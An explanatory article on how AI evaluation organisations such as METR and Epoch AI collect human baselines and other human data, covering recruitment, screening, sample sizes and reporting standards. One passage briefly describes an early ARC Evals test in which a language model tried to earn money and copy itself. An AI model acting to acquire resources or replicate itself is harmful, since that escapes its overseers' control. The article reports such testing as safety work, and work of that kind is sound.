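# Human data collection for AI evaluation, and why evaluation organisations hire people to lead it

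## What human data is and what a human-data lead does

In AI evaluation, human data is information that people produce for a study of an AI system. It covers their attempts at the system's tasks, the questions they write for it, the grades they give its answers, and their behaviour when working with or without AI. These people, here called contributors, may be contractors, invited experts, crowd workers or participants in an experiment. Evaluation organisations, which test AI systems and report on them, collect human data because running a test on a computer, even thousands of times, does not show how hard the test is for a person. Such organisations include METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, the research group Epoch AI, and the UK AI Security Institute. In some organisations one person, the human-data lead, recruits, instructs and pays the contributors and checks their work. In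 others, researchers or an outside company do this.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 a score of 2.3, a number that means nothing until one knows which people stand behind it. TasteVal is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, for one part of research skill: designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. In each of its eight tasks the model only proposes experiments. A second AI system, the same one in every run, writes the code and runs it on a single graphics processor, for up to 40 hours of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers, some of them recently at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Oxford, to do the same job with the same assistant and the same budget. At least two attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the reference. The score is a ratio:

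*compute multiplier = computing time the best expert needs to reach a result ÷ computing time the model needs to reach it*

If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. If the best available expert had needed 40 hours, the same run would have had a multiplier of 4. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the skill of their baseliners (people who attempt a task so that researchers can measure human performance on it) can affect both the multipliers and the estimate of how quickly multipliers double from one generation of models to the next.

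Most benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, counted 146 papers with one and 305 without.

### Four kinds of human data

A human baseline is a measurement of how people perform on the tasks that an AI system faces. The conditions should match too, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) calls for the same instructions, response format and access to outside tools. Baselines differ in how much AI help people are allowed. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems build other AI agents, two people attempted each task within a soft limit of four hours and could use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The AI agent trailed the better of the two on most tasks. This baseline describes people with AI help throughout, so a reader who took it for unaided human skill would misjudge the agent's progress. The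 TasteVal experts had an AI system to write their code but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. METR's time horizons also depend on human baselines. They express an AI system's ability as the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability.

Expert-written tasks and questions make up the test itself. METR once advertised for someone to recruit and lead a team of software and research engineers who would write suites of tasks in a common format, so that researchers could determine whether a model was dangerous. Tasks are slow to write. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each TasteVal task took 30 hours on average to design and build, or about 240 hours for a benchmark of eight. Repeating the test also doesn't fix mistakes made at this stage, since a wrong answer key will mark a correct answer wrong every time.

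Evaluators need human grades and judgements when no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's evaluations project that later became METR, built a web interface to collect them. ARC Evals' *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus* describes a model proposing several possible next actions at each step of a task. Contractors added their own options and rated the quality of the model's. They could also tag a step with the ability it required, which let researchers see where in a long task the model went wrong.

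The last kind of human data is the behaviour of participants in an uplift study, an experiment that compares people who have AI help with people who do not. The study measures the people, with the AI system as the treatment. For example, METR ran a randomised trial of software developers' productivity, and a later METR job posting lists close review of video recordings of those developers as part of its researchers' work.

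A single study often needs more than one of these. TasteVal needed both task-writing and baselines. A contributor who is good at one kind of work may be poor at another. For example, a good programmer may write unclear tasks, and a careful grader may be unable to do the work they grade.

### Evaluation data and training data

AI companies also collect human data to train models, and this work shares people, suppliers and vocabulary with data collection for evaluation. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Human Data* describes a team that turns human feedback into signals for both training and evaluation, while OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Research* calls the systems that gather this feedback essential to training the company's most advanced models. Data vendors, which supply contributors or finished human data for a fee, also work on both training and evaluation. Mercor's *Human Baseliner for Open-Ended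 ML Research Tasks (Train AI Models Part Time!)* mentions training in its title, but the job is evaluation work in which machine-learning engineers attempt research tasks under the same time and computing limits as AI agents, so that the agents' scores can be compared with human ones.

Errors do more harm in a human baseline than in training data. Suppose that contractors rate 100,000 answers for training and, through haste, get one in twenty wrong at random. Each rating changes the model only a little, and much of the effect of the wrong ratings cancels out because they push in no consistent direction. Consistent errors do not cancel out (if raters favour long answers, the model will learn to write long answers), but the developer still has a chance to notice them when testing the finished model. A baseline usually comes from a handful of people, and no later test checks it.

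The scoring rule of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, makes the cost easy to calculate. For each level that an AI system completes, the score is the square of a ratio, up to a cap of 115%:

*score = (actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the AI system took)²*

With a human baseline of 10 actions, a system that takes 100 scores 1%. If the baseline is mistakenly set at 12, the same performance scores 1.44%. A 20% error in the baseline therefore inflates the score by 44% for every system below the cap on that level. The ranking of the AI systems on that level stays the same, and only their distance from people changes. In a total over many levels, the ranking can change too, because a level with an inflated baseline weighs more than it should. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 had good protection against this. According to *VISTA* (2026), which reuses their baseline,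 486 members of the general public took part in their study, and the baseline for each level is the upper median among first-time players who completed it, so one unusually good or bad player hardly affects it.

*CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through ten psychology experiments, shows how reusing old human data can distort scores. Most of its baselines come from published studies in which people did somewhat different versions of the tasks. Part of the scoring measures how far an agent's result is from the human mean, in standard deviations. If the borrowed mean is half a standard deviation too low, every agent gains half a point. The baseline for the picture-recognition task is probably too low, because CogArena's images are likely easier for people to recognise than the photographs in the original study. This would make the agents look better than they are. The planned remedy is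 to have people do all ten tasks on CogArena's own platform.

Evaluation organisations sometimes want training data too. The Alignment Research Center advertised a job in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The person hired would also plan which data to collect for it. The purpose was still to measure what models can do. A model may not show an ability until someone has trained or prompted it well, so an evaluator who tests it only without further training may wrongly report that it lacks a dangerous ability.

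### The job at ARC Evals and METR

At ARC Evals, the project's head at first recruited contributors herself. In July 2022, in *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)*, Barnes (2022) sought three to ten contractors at $50 an hour to join the three or four contractors and interns she already had. They would act as the environment in a text-based game while a language model tried to earn money and copy itself. They would also suggest good actions and judge the model's. She was still looking in September. One early recruit commented under the post that they had spent too much of the time thinking about how to improve the process to be of much use at the task itself. Another post that year, *Evaluations project ARC is hiring a researcher and a webdev*, advertised for two technical employees but nobody to run the contractors.

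The Alignment Research Center's description of a separate job, Human Data Lead, survives as an undated repost on the job board PromptHero. The mission it describes is mostly management. The lead would find, evaluate, recruit and supervise skilled contractors, make sure their instructions were clear and their incentives appropriate, and keep them motivated. Where the work fell short, the lead would arrange training, mentoring or pairing, and find and fix whatever most limited the supply of good data. The lead would also decide when to use outside contracting services. In the sample task, contractors use only typed commands to find out which open-source language model is the most capable and set it up on a new server. Few crowd workers could do that, and a lead who couldn't would struggle to tell whether a contractor had done it well.

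The three example projects show more about the job than the mission does. In one, the lead starts with a small set of expert ratings, perhaps 100, of complex trajectories (full records of the steps an AI system took in a task). The lead then has a team of contractors extend the set into a large dataset while keeping the ratings close to the experts' standard. Experts are too scarce to rate everything, so the quality of the dataset depends on how well the contractors reproduce expert judgement on cases no expert has seen. The lead can check this by mixing some of the expert-rated trajectories in with the new ones and comparing the contractors' ratings with the experts'.

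In another project, the lead talks with researchers about how contractors should label the data, then writes instructions that contractors can follow. This is partly research, because instructions can be ambiguous. "Rate how good this action is" might mean how likely the action is to succeed or how sensible it was given the information the model had at the time, and two conscientious raters who read it differently will disagree. The last project is a small comparison of contracting services for a given task, to find out which of them, if any, could meet the project's standard. A lead who may reject them all is in a stronger position than one who must choose a winner.

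ARC Evals wanted a human-data lead who had organised fast-moving projects with many people, understood language models and how to fine-tune them with human data, could analyse data, and knew the command line well enough to produce high-quality data personally. This combination is uncommon. The 80,000 Hours career guide *Data collection for AI alignment* lists similar skills, plus front-end software skills and an aptitude for entrepreneurship or operations, and says anyone with three or more of them is probably a better candidate than most. It attributes the shortage to people finding data collection less glamorous than research.

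In a companion posting, also a repost, the Alignment Research Center sought an engineer to build the pipelines that would carry data from contractors to researchers, including a workflow for checking whether contractors agreed on their labels. The lead was responsible for the people and the engineer for the pipelines, though low agreement among contractors would concern both.

The Human Data Lead description probably dates from around the beginning of 2023, and very likely from before that autumn. It introduces the evaluations project as a new team, in a paragraph that also opens ARC Evals' *General Expression of Interest*, and METR (2023) gives 18 January as the posting date for its version of that form. ARC Evals' last advertisement for a web engineer has a new introduction, which mentions Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. According to a note on the repost of the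 Human Data Lead description, ARC Evals had filled the job.

If so, METR was filling the role a second time when Barnes (2023), in *METR is hiring!*, announced four vacancies on 27 December 2023, including Human Data Lead. She called high-quality feedback on agent behaviour a "key bottleneck" to improving AI agents' performance. The lead would relieve it by recruiting and managing skilled contractors. Both the notice and the earlier description concern feedback, ratings and demonstrations. Neither mentions human baselines, which feature more in other METR postings. METR asked researchers to validate evaluations by analysing how baseliners performed, *Senior Software Engineer* points applicants to METR's own software for running baselines, and *Contractor Software Engineers* offered engineers $100 an hour plus bonuses to attempt tasks.

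A METR jobs page lists both a Human Data Lead and an engineer for the "Human Data Pipeline". Both jobs resemble ones that ARC Evals had advertised, but the page is undated, so it is unclear how long METR kept trying to fill either. After additions in March 2026, METR's job feed had three entries (METR, 2026): a cloud infrastructure engineer, a general research and engineering post, and the old expression-of-interest form. None was for human data. The available records indicate that ARC Evals had a dedicated lead in 2023 and was looking for one at the end of that year, but they do not show whether the job continued under that title.

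The lead's work begins before contributors see a task. The lead agrees with the researchers what the study will compare and which people belong in it, then drafts the instructions and has a few people try them while they are still easy to change. Candidates do a short screening task to show whether they are skilled enough, and the lead sets pay and bonuses that do not reward haste. Once the attempts, questions or grades start to come in, the lead tracks working time, answers queries, compares graders with one another and with known correct grades, and looks for AI contamination, meaning AI assistance in data that should come from unaided people. The analysis and published report come last, but the lead needs to keep records for them from the start, because the details are hard to reconstruct afterwards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities,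 asks developers who use a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI system's.

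## Choosing which people to compare with, and how many

Before recruiting anyone, the human-data lead and the researchers need to agree on the claim they hope to publish. "The model solves these puzzles better than most adults" and "the model does this work as well as the people employed to do it" require different contributors, so a baseline collected for one cannot support the other. (A claim that AI makes people better at something requires an uplift study with random assignment instead.) The group a baseline represents is called its reference population.

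For broad claims about human-level ability, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Wide sampling captures the range of human ability, and the schooling requirement accounts for the many real-world tasks that need knowledge people acquire through formal education. Such a sample would not suit TasteVal, because most adults could not design a machine-learning experiment. Their baseline would be near zero, and even a poor model would count as superhuman. Jaffe and Sherburn chose researchers with experience directly related to the tasks. They also gave each researcher a high-level summary of the problem and paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting. Their baseline therefore describes specialists who have just prepared, which is a harder standard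 than specialists who have not.

Claims about jobs usually need a comparison with trained professionals of ordinary ability, who fall between these extremes. If a team recruits the best people it can find and calls them "human professionals", it sets a higher standard for the AI without telling its readers.

In tests for dangerous capabilities, the choice of people to compare a model with can determine whether it needs further testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the hypothetical example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science and engineering undergraduates score 60%. Because the test is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, a model that scores below 60% very likely lacks the dangerous ability, while a model that scores above 60% needs further testing. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio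 benchmark evaluations?*, suggest expert performance as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. The undergraduate threshold is more cautious, because it would require further testing of a model that beats undergraduates but not experts, and the expert threshold would not.

An evaluation organisation may know which people it wants to compare with and still be unable to get them. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition held at MIT in 2025 to find a human baseline for the group's mathematics benchmark. Around forty exceptional undergraduates and subject specialists worked in eight teams. Ideally, each team would have had a specialist in each of the four advanced fields that the questions covered, but none did. On average, the teams solved 19% of the 23 questions (between four and five), while OpenAI's model o4-mini-medium solved 22% (five).

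Other ways of counting put people ahead. At least one team solved 35% of the questions, although this gives people eight tries at each question and the model one. The competition also had a larger share of research-level questions than the full benchmark (70% against 40%). Reweighting the results to match the full benchmark raises the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. Epoch AI doubted this correction because it also gives o4-mini-medium about 37%, but the model scored 19% on the full benchmark.

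None of these choices changes the ranking for a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that the model scored 87% in Epoch AI's 2026 evaluation on the three tiers that the competition drew on, far above every version of the baseline. The comparison is still with people who had four and a half hours for the whole set, so it does not show how specialists would do with a week per problem.

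### What "better than humans" means on ARC-AGI-3

The meaning of "better than humans" can change even when the test and the participants stay the same. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, describes the benchmark's game-like environments as 100% solvable by humans. According to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, this means at least two people in a panel of about ten beat each environment. Every environment meets this standard because the foundation revised or dropped those that didn't. It tested 414 candidate environments to build a benchmark of 135.

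Individual attempts succeeded much less often. On the 25 public environments, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded, and on 15 of those environments fewer than half did. An AI system that solved 60% of these environments would do better than a typical person but still fall well short of "humans" in the foundation's sense.

Whether an environment passes the two-person rule also depends on how many people try it. If one person in five can solve an environment, a panel of ten has a 62% chance of including at least two who do. One public environment received 54 attempts, and at that rate at least two solves would be almost certain. A larger panel therefore makes it easier to show that humans can solve an environment, even if people are no better at the task.

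Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on both success and the number of actions taken, so ARC Prize must decide which player's action count to use as the baseline. The benchmark divides the baseline by the AI system's action count and squares the result. Suppose five players finish a level in 10, 12, 20, 26 and 40 actions, and an AI system takes 20. The system scores 25% against the best player, 36% against the second-best and 100% against the median. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player. It switched to the median after finding a level on which one unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest route, so the baseline partly measured luck. Together with a higher cap on level scores, the switch raised scores by only about half a percentage point, at a time when the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

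The choice matters more when a model is close to human performance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline includes only people who finished the level, because someone who gave up has no action count to include. Astra therefore beat the median successful player, who is better than the median participant. Very few people may finish a hard level. For example, two of the twelve people who tried the environment sp80 finished its last level, and ARC Prize's rule sets the baseline at the higher of their two action counts.

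Exclusion rules also affect the result. *ARC-AGI-3* counts a session as an attempt only if the player took more than 30 actions in under 30 minutes. The foundation also left out a few participants who rushed through the environments and abandoned the harder ones, apparently because they had misread the bonus scheme. These exclusions make sense if the claim is about people who are trying. But a participant who quits after 20 actions does not count as a failure, while an AI system that stops early gets no credit for the levels it did not finish.

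### Giving people and models the same test

The model's score also depends on its working conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The second set-up is arguably closer to the human participants' conditions, because they had no scratch pad but could remember their recent reasoning without one. Another set-up let the model write and run its own code, but ARC Prize cautions that those results describe the model and its tools together, since the participants had no code interpreter.

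People and AI systems can rarely be tested under exactly the same conditions. In ARC-AGI-3, the foundation gave both the same information, and neither knew the rules of the games at the start. But the human sessions had a time limit for each environment, while the *ARC-AGI-3* protocol stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. These limits could stop a person who is careful but slow, or a model that is fast but wastes actions. Both limits are acceptable, but readers need to know about them.

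Time limits can hold people back more than models. The FrontierMath teams had 270 minutes for 23 questions, so a team of four that split the work evenly had about 47 minutes of one person's time for each question. Participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent around 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini-medium took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Epoch AI thought people might have done substantially better with more time, and pointed to related work on machine-learning tasks in which human performance kept improving after AI performance had levelled off. A human baseline measures what people can do in a given amount of time, and one way to choose that amount is to pilot the test first. In another of its worked examples, *STREAM (ChemBio)* bases an eight-hour limit on a trial with three experts who then take no part in the baseline.

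The format of the questions matters as much as the time. The Virology Capabilities Test, written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of questions about laboratory problems. The test-taker must pick every correct option in the harder version, but only a single correct option in the easier one. Reed and colleagues found that OpenAI tested its model o3 on the easier version, where it scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1 on the harder version, so the easier format had hidden real progress. The published expert score comes from the harder version, so comparing it with a model's score on the easier one gives the model an advantage unrelated to virology.

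Scoring can go wrong in a similar way. If people answer only the questions in their own field and the model answers all of them, their average scores cover different sets of questions. If a grader accepts roughly right answers from people but a program marks the model's answers correct only when they match exactly, the difference in grading accounts for part of the gap in scores. The simplest precaution is to have the same grader mark both sets of answers without knowing which are which.

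### The review of 115 baselines

In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) examined how well researchers handle these choices by reviewing 115 human baselines in evaluations of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most current AI products. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between people and models, even though claims of "super-human" performance are common.

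Wei and colleagues drew their standard from measurement theory and from research on AI evaluation. Measurement theory studies whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, and whether it would give the same result again. The research on AI evaluation covers problems specific to models. After reviewing both, they wrote a framework of recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline, condensed it into a checklist, and applied the checklist to the 115 baselines. A research team can use the same checklist while planning a study, when problems are easier to fix. Readers have little reason to trust a baseline that is either careless or badly described, though a review like this cannot always distinguish between the two.

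*STREAM (ChemBio)* bases several requirements on work by Wei and colleagues. It cites them on the noise that small samples cause, the bias that recruitment can introduce, and the risk that a test shortened for people to save money is no longer comparable with the full test the model takes. People who lack time, suitable tools or a reason to try will score below their ability, and the model will look more capable than it is.

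### How many attempts are enough

Suppose that each attempt at a task either succeeds or fails. The uncertainty in the measured success rate is then

*SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)*

Here *p* is the success rate as a fraction, *n* is the number of independent attempts, and *SE* is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. Miller (2024) uses this formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for test questions marked right or wrong. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured rate. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 such studies.

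If people succeed 60% of the time, *p(1 − p)* is 0.24. With 20 attempts, the standard error is √(0.24 / 20), or about 0.11, and the interval is about ±21 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 81%.

| Independent attempts | 95% margin at 60% success |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±21 points |
| 50 | ±14 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 200 | ±7 points |
| 800 | ±3 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many attempts, so precision soon becomes expensive.

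The difference between a model's score and a human score is less certain than either score alone, because it includes the errors in both. If the model succeeds in 75% of 200 attempts and people succeed in 60% of 20, the margin of error on the 15-point difference is about ±22 points, so the model may not be better. With 200 human attempts, the margin falls to about ±9 points and the model is clearly ahead. Running the model thousands more times would barely narrow the ±22-point margin, because nearly all of that uncertainty comes from having only 20 human attempts.

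*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends setting the sample size with a power calculation, which estimates how many attempts would give a good chance of detecting a difference that matters. Suppose the model's true lead is 15 points and its own success rate is known exactly. With 41 human attempts, the margin on the human rate is ±15 points. Chance will make the measured lead smaller than 15 points about half the time, and the study would then miss the lead. Detecting it with 80% probability takes about 84 attempts.

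The formula breaks down for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. All ten people who tried one ARC-AGI-3 environment solved it, which gives a standard error of zero, as if the matter were certain. Yet if only 75% of people could solve it, ten out of ten would still happen about once in 18 panels. Intervals designed for small samples avoid this. (Completion times need different treatment again, and researchers often average them with a geometric mean.)

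#### Why repeated attempts count for less

The *n* in the formula counts independent attempts, and two attempts by the same person are not independent. A strong programmer tends to succeed at most tasks and a weak one to fail at most of them, so a second attempt by either tells us partly what the first already did. Miller gives a correction for test questions that come in related groups, and it applies equally well to attempts grouped by person. If each person makes *m* attempts, and any two attempts by one person have correlation *r*, the correction reduces to

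*effective number of attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)*

If 20 people make ten attempts each and the correlation between attempts by the same person is zero, the data are worth 200 independent attempts. If the correlation is 0.3, they are worth about 54, and the margin of error is ±13 points instead of ±7. If each person always succeeds or always fails, the correlation is 1 and they are worth only 20. Miller found a large effect in real data from DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Correcting for this grouping made the standard error for an Anthropic model about three times as large, so the test's 9,622 questions were worth roughly 1,000 independent ones.

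Attempts on the same task overlap in a similar way. Fifty people attempting one debugging problem will show how hard that problem is, but little about debugging in general. Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. Some of the uncertainty comes from which questions were chosen, and more attempts at the same questions cannot remove it. In one of his examples, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly across questions from 0% to 100%. With 200 attempts, each by a different person, the margin is about ±7 points if every attempt is at a different task and about ±14 if ten people attempt each of 20 tasks. Spreading people over more tasks therefore gives a better estimate of general skill. Several people per task are still worth having when researchers need to know how hard each task is, or when one bad attempt could ruin a task's baseline.

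Giving people and the model the same tasks also helps. Hard tasks tend to be hard for both, so comparing scores task by task cancels some of the variation. By Miller's formula, if the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them this way halves the variance of the difference between them at no extra cost.

A baseline that uses the best attempt, as TasteVal's does, also depends on how many experts attempt the task. Adding an expert can raise the baseline but never lower it, so a task with four experts will on average have a higher baseline than the same task with two. The definition of such a baseline should include the number of attempts, which should be the same for every task if the scores are to be comparable.

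### What a report must disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* turns much of this into reporting rules. METR's *Careers* page lists it among the standards to which METR has contributed. An evaluation earns one point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria, and three of these apply when there is a human baseline:

- **The people.** The minimum is their number and qualifications. For experts, this includes their field and their education or professional experience. Full credit also requires an account of how the team recruited them and of any likely bias, such as drawing every expert from one research group.
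- **The results.** The minimum is a suitable summary of human performance. Full credit adds a measure of uncertainty, a reason for the choice of summary, and any important differences between the people's test and the model's.
- **The conditions.** The minimum is the time allowed and the resources available, such as internet access. Full credit adds how the team motivated people, how long they actually spent on a typical question, and any sign that they did not try or did not follow the instructions.

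All of this must appear in the model report itself, even if another organisation collected the baseline and published the details elsewhere. This prevents the familiar problem of a developer quoting an expert score from an old paper without telling the reader that it came from a different version of the test. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could get full marks for fully describing a bad baseline, although readers would at least be able to see that it was bad.

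Reed and colleagues checked three model reports from spring 2025, all published before the standard. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people, so readers could see that it had improved but not how capable it was. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model scored higher than experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons used the mismatched virology formats, which favour the model, so the overall result is somewhat weaker than it looks.

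Two hundred independent attempts by specialists are beyond most budgets, and some tests need experts who hardly exist in such numbers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lets a report leave out a human baseline because of cost, legal obstacles or safety risks, or because people's scores would add no new information. The report must give the reason, and for full credit on grounds of cost it might include a rough estimate of what the baseline would have cost. Reporting is also much cheaper than recruiting. A small team that can afford only six experts can state that number, give the wide interval that results, and limit its claim to match.

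A report without a human baseline must offer some other way to interpret the score. A panel of specialists can agree in advance which scores would be worrying, preferably through several structured rounds of judgement. A developer whose model is not among the most advanced can instead show that a stronger model scores higher. This comparison takes little effort, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that as the strongest models improve, a score that would once have caused alarm can seem low next to theirs.

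## Recruiting, testing and paying contributors

Where the lead recruits people affects who takes part. Work that most educated adults can do suits a participant panel, a company's standing list of people who take part in studies for pay. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers used one such panel, Prolific, to recruit 424 fact-checkers it had already vetted for AI evaluation work. They required an approval rate of at least 80% on earlier studies. Participants completed an average of 18 items each in about 53 minutes, at £15 an hour. Pay for the whole dataset came to roughly £5,700, which is very little by the standards of expert work. But people who regularly check facts for AI studies are not representative of the public. The researchers also had to leave out Italy and Germany because several links in the tasks did not work there.

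Panels can also filter by occupation. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), a survey about which tasks AI should take over, started with 21 professional categories on Prolific. It kept the 202 workers who passed attention checks (questions that anyone reading carefully gets right) and said they were highly familiar with at least one typical task in their occupation. Self-reported familiarity is enough for a study that asks people about their own jobs, but it is weak evidence that someone can do a hard task within a time limit.

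Freelance marketplaces such as Upwork show a candidate's past projects, client ratings and rates, so a lead can be choosier. But few leading machine-learning researchers look for work there, and professional networks and referrals are often the only way to reach them. Colleagues can identify good researchers and persuade them to reply. METR has used referrals to find staff, and Barnes offered $5,000 for a referral that led to a hire. However, people tend to recommend people like themselves, so a pool built on referrals becomes less varied as it grows.

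With a data vendor, the lead gets contributors sooner but sees less of how they were chosen. It is worth asking how many candidates the vendor rejected and why, and giving the vendor's contributors the same screening task as everyone else. Whichever sources the lead uses, they should record where each contributor came from. This takes almost no effort and lets researchers check later whether contributors from different sources performed differently.

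### Credentials and screening tasks

Identity checks come before skill tests. A skilled applicant may pass the screening and then hand the work to someone who charges less, or one person may sign up under two names, leading researchers to wrongly count two attempts as independent. A short video call about the applicant's past work and a check that their name matches the payment account should catch most of these cases. The lead can also compare the call with later recordings.

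Many teams rely on credentials to judge skill. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on computer-based biology work, such as designing DNA fragments and programming a laboratory robot. Its baseliners needed a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of practical molecular biology and at least two years of Python programming. The team checked their résumés. On a scale from 0 to 1, these experts averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 on the three tasks, and every AI model tested beat the median expert.

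Some of the experts' mistakes were biological, but several submissions contained programming errors. "Two years of Python" can describe someone who develops software daily or someone who occasionally plots a graph, and a half-hour coding exercise would have distinguished the two. Screening out the weaker programmers would probably have raised the scores, but it would also have changed the reference population from biologists to the much smaller group of biologists who program well. Liu and colleagues instead suggest letting people use their usual tools. A biologist designing DNA fragments would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand, not write a script.

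In its early 2025 recruitment notice for baseliners, METR told engineers that they did not need credentials, because it would judge them on a sample task. It expected the task to take between 15 minutes and eight hours, and it paid candidates to do it. A long unpaid test mostly attracts people with time to spare. Payment reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a busy specialist may not have eight free hours at any price.

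A single screening task can let through many weak candidates. Suppose that 30 of 100 applicants are skilled enough, and that 90% of the skilled applicants and 20% of the rest pass a one-hour task. Then 27 skilled and 14 unskilled people pass, so about a third of those who pass are unskilled. A second, independent task with the same pass rates leaves about 24 skilled people and three unskilled. At $100 an hour, the two rounds cost $14,100, or about $520 for each person accepted. That is worth paying if the candidates will work on eight-hour projects, but far too much if they will only answer a one-hour questionnaire.

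A screening task with a high pass mark biases the sample, because it selects people who are better than the profession they are supposed to represent. If half of all qualified engineers can finish a task in four hours and the other half need eight, the typical time for a sample of both groups is between five and six hours. If screening removes the slower half, the measured time falls to four hours, and an AI system that completes the task will seem to have done something easier than it has. Selecting people by credentials excludes those who taught themselves and leaves a wide spread of skill among the rest, but readers know roughly who "biologists with doctorates" are.

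How a team scores its screening test also matters. *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025) used eight professional recruiters, hired through Upwork, to judge which of two LinkedIn profiles better suited a search. The researchers included a test batch without labelling it as a test, so that nobody would try harder than usual, and then selected the half of the panel who agreed most often with the majority. The whole exercise cost $3,079. Leaving the test batch unlabelled is a good idea, and a lead can be open about it by telling contributors at the start that some batches will be checks. Selecting by agreement with the majority is riskier. A recruiter who notices something the others miss will look unreliable, and the recruiters who remain will agree with one another partly because the researchers chose them for it. Items with a known correct answer are a safer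 test where they exist.

For most baselines, it is sensible to define the population by credentials and use a screening task to remove people who cannot do the work at all. The pass mark should require only basic competence. The report should state how many people applied and how many passed, because a baseline from 40 of 50 applicants means something different from a baseline from the best 5.

### Training contributors and keeping them

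New contributors lose time to things unrelated to their skill. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) watched recordings of 50 baselines for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's time horizons. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A paid practice task in the same software would remove some of this delay from the timed attempts.

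Whether to give contributors feedback between tasks is a harder choice. Liu and colleagues think their experts would have done better if they had received comments on their first task before starting the later ones. Some might then have spent less time on background research and more on checking their answers. But people who have had feedback on two similar tasks have been coached for the test, and the AI agents had not. The lead should settle this with the researchers in advance and treat every contributor alike. Feedback about format and effort ("you submitted without running the simulator") is fairly safe, but feedback that reveals how to solve a task can spoil later attempts at related ones, especially if contributors know each other.

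Keeping a good contributor saves the cost of screening a replacement, and people stay for reasons such as prompt payment, steady work and quick answers to their questions. METR said in its notice that it had recently raised its rate and might pay very skilled baseliners more. However, long-standing contributors become faster just from getting used to the organisation's style of task. To deal with this, the lead can compare people's early and late attempts and bring in some newcomers throughout the study. A few contributors can also end up supplying most of the data, which the lead can address by capping each person's share of attempts, perhaps at a fifth.

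### Sampling from one's own circle

Referrals are so convenient that an organisation may never recruit any other way. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the critic Witkin accuses METR of this. Most of METR's longer tasks come from HCAST, its collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks. Witkin counts 286 successful baselines for the 97 HCAST tasks in the time-horizon paper, about three per task, and notes that the same people did many of them. He argues that METR found these people through its own network, and that nobody can generalise to humans at large from "a few of your LinkedIn connections". He also objects to how METR paid them.

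The criticism of the sample's size is sound, since three people per task give a very rough estimate of how long it takes. The effect of recruiting from METR's circle is harder to predict. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its regularly updated results page, describes the baseliners as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They may well be faster than a typical engineer, in which case METR's task times are too short for the profession as a whole and its time horizons understate what AI can do. People in METR's circle may also know what the study is for and care how it comes out, which could push the results either way.

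Witkin thinks METR's baseline times are too long, and his best evidence is an experiment by METR itself. Kwa and colleagues gave some real programming problems from METR's own code to outside baseliners and to the METR staff who maintained that code. The staff were 5 to 18 times faster. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a baseliner 81. The gap comes mostly from knowing the code, and recruiting engineers from outside METR's circle would not close it, because they would not know the code either. The better response is to say which kind of worker the baseline describes, as METR does on its results page. It concedes that its times are probably longer than experts need in their everyday jobs, and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer.

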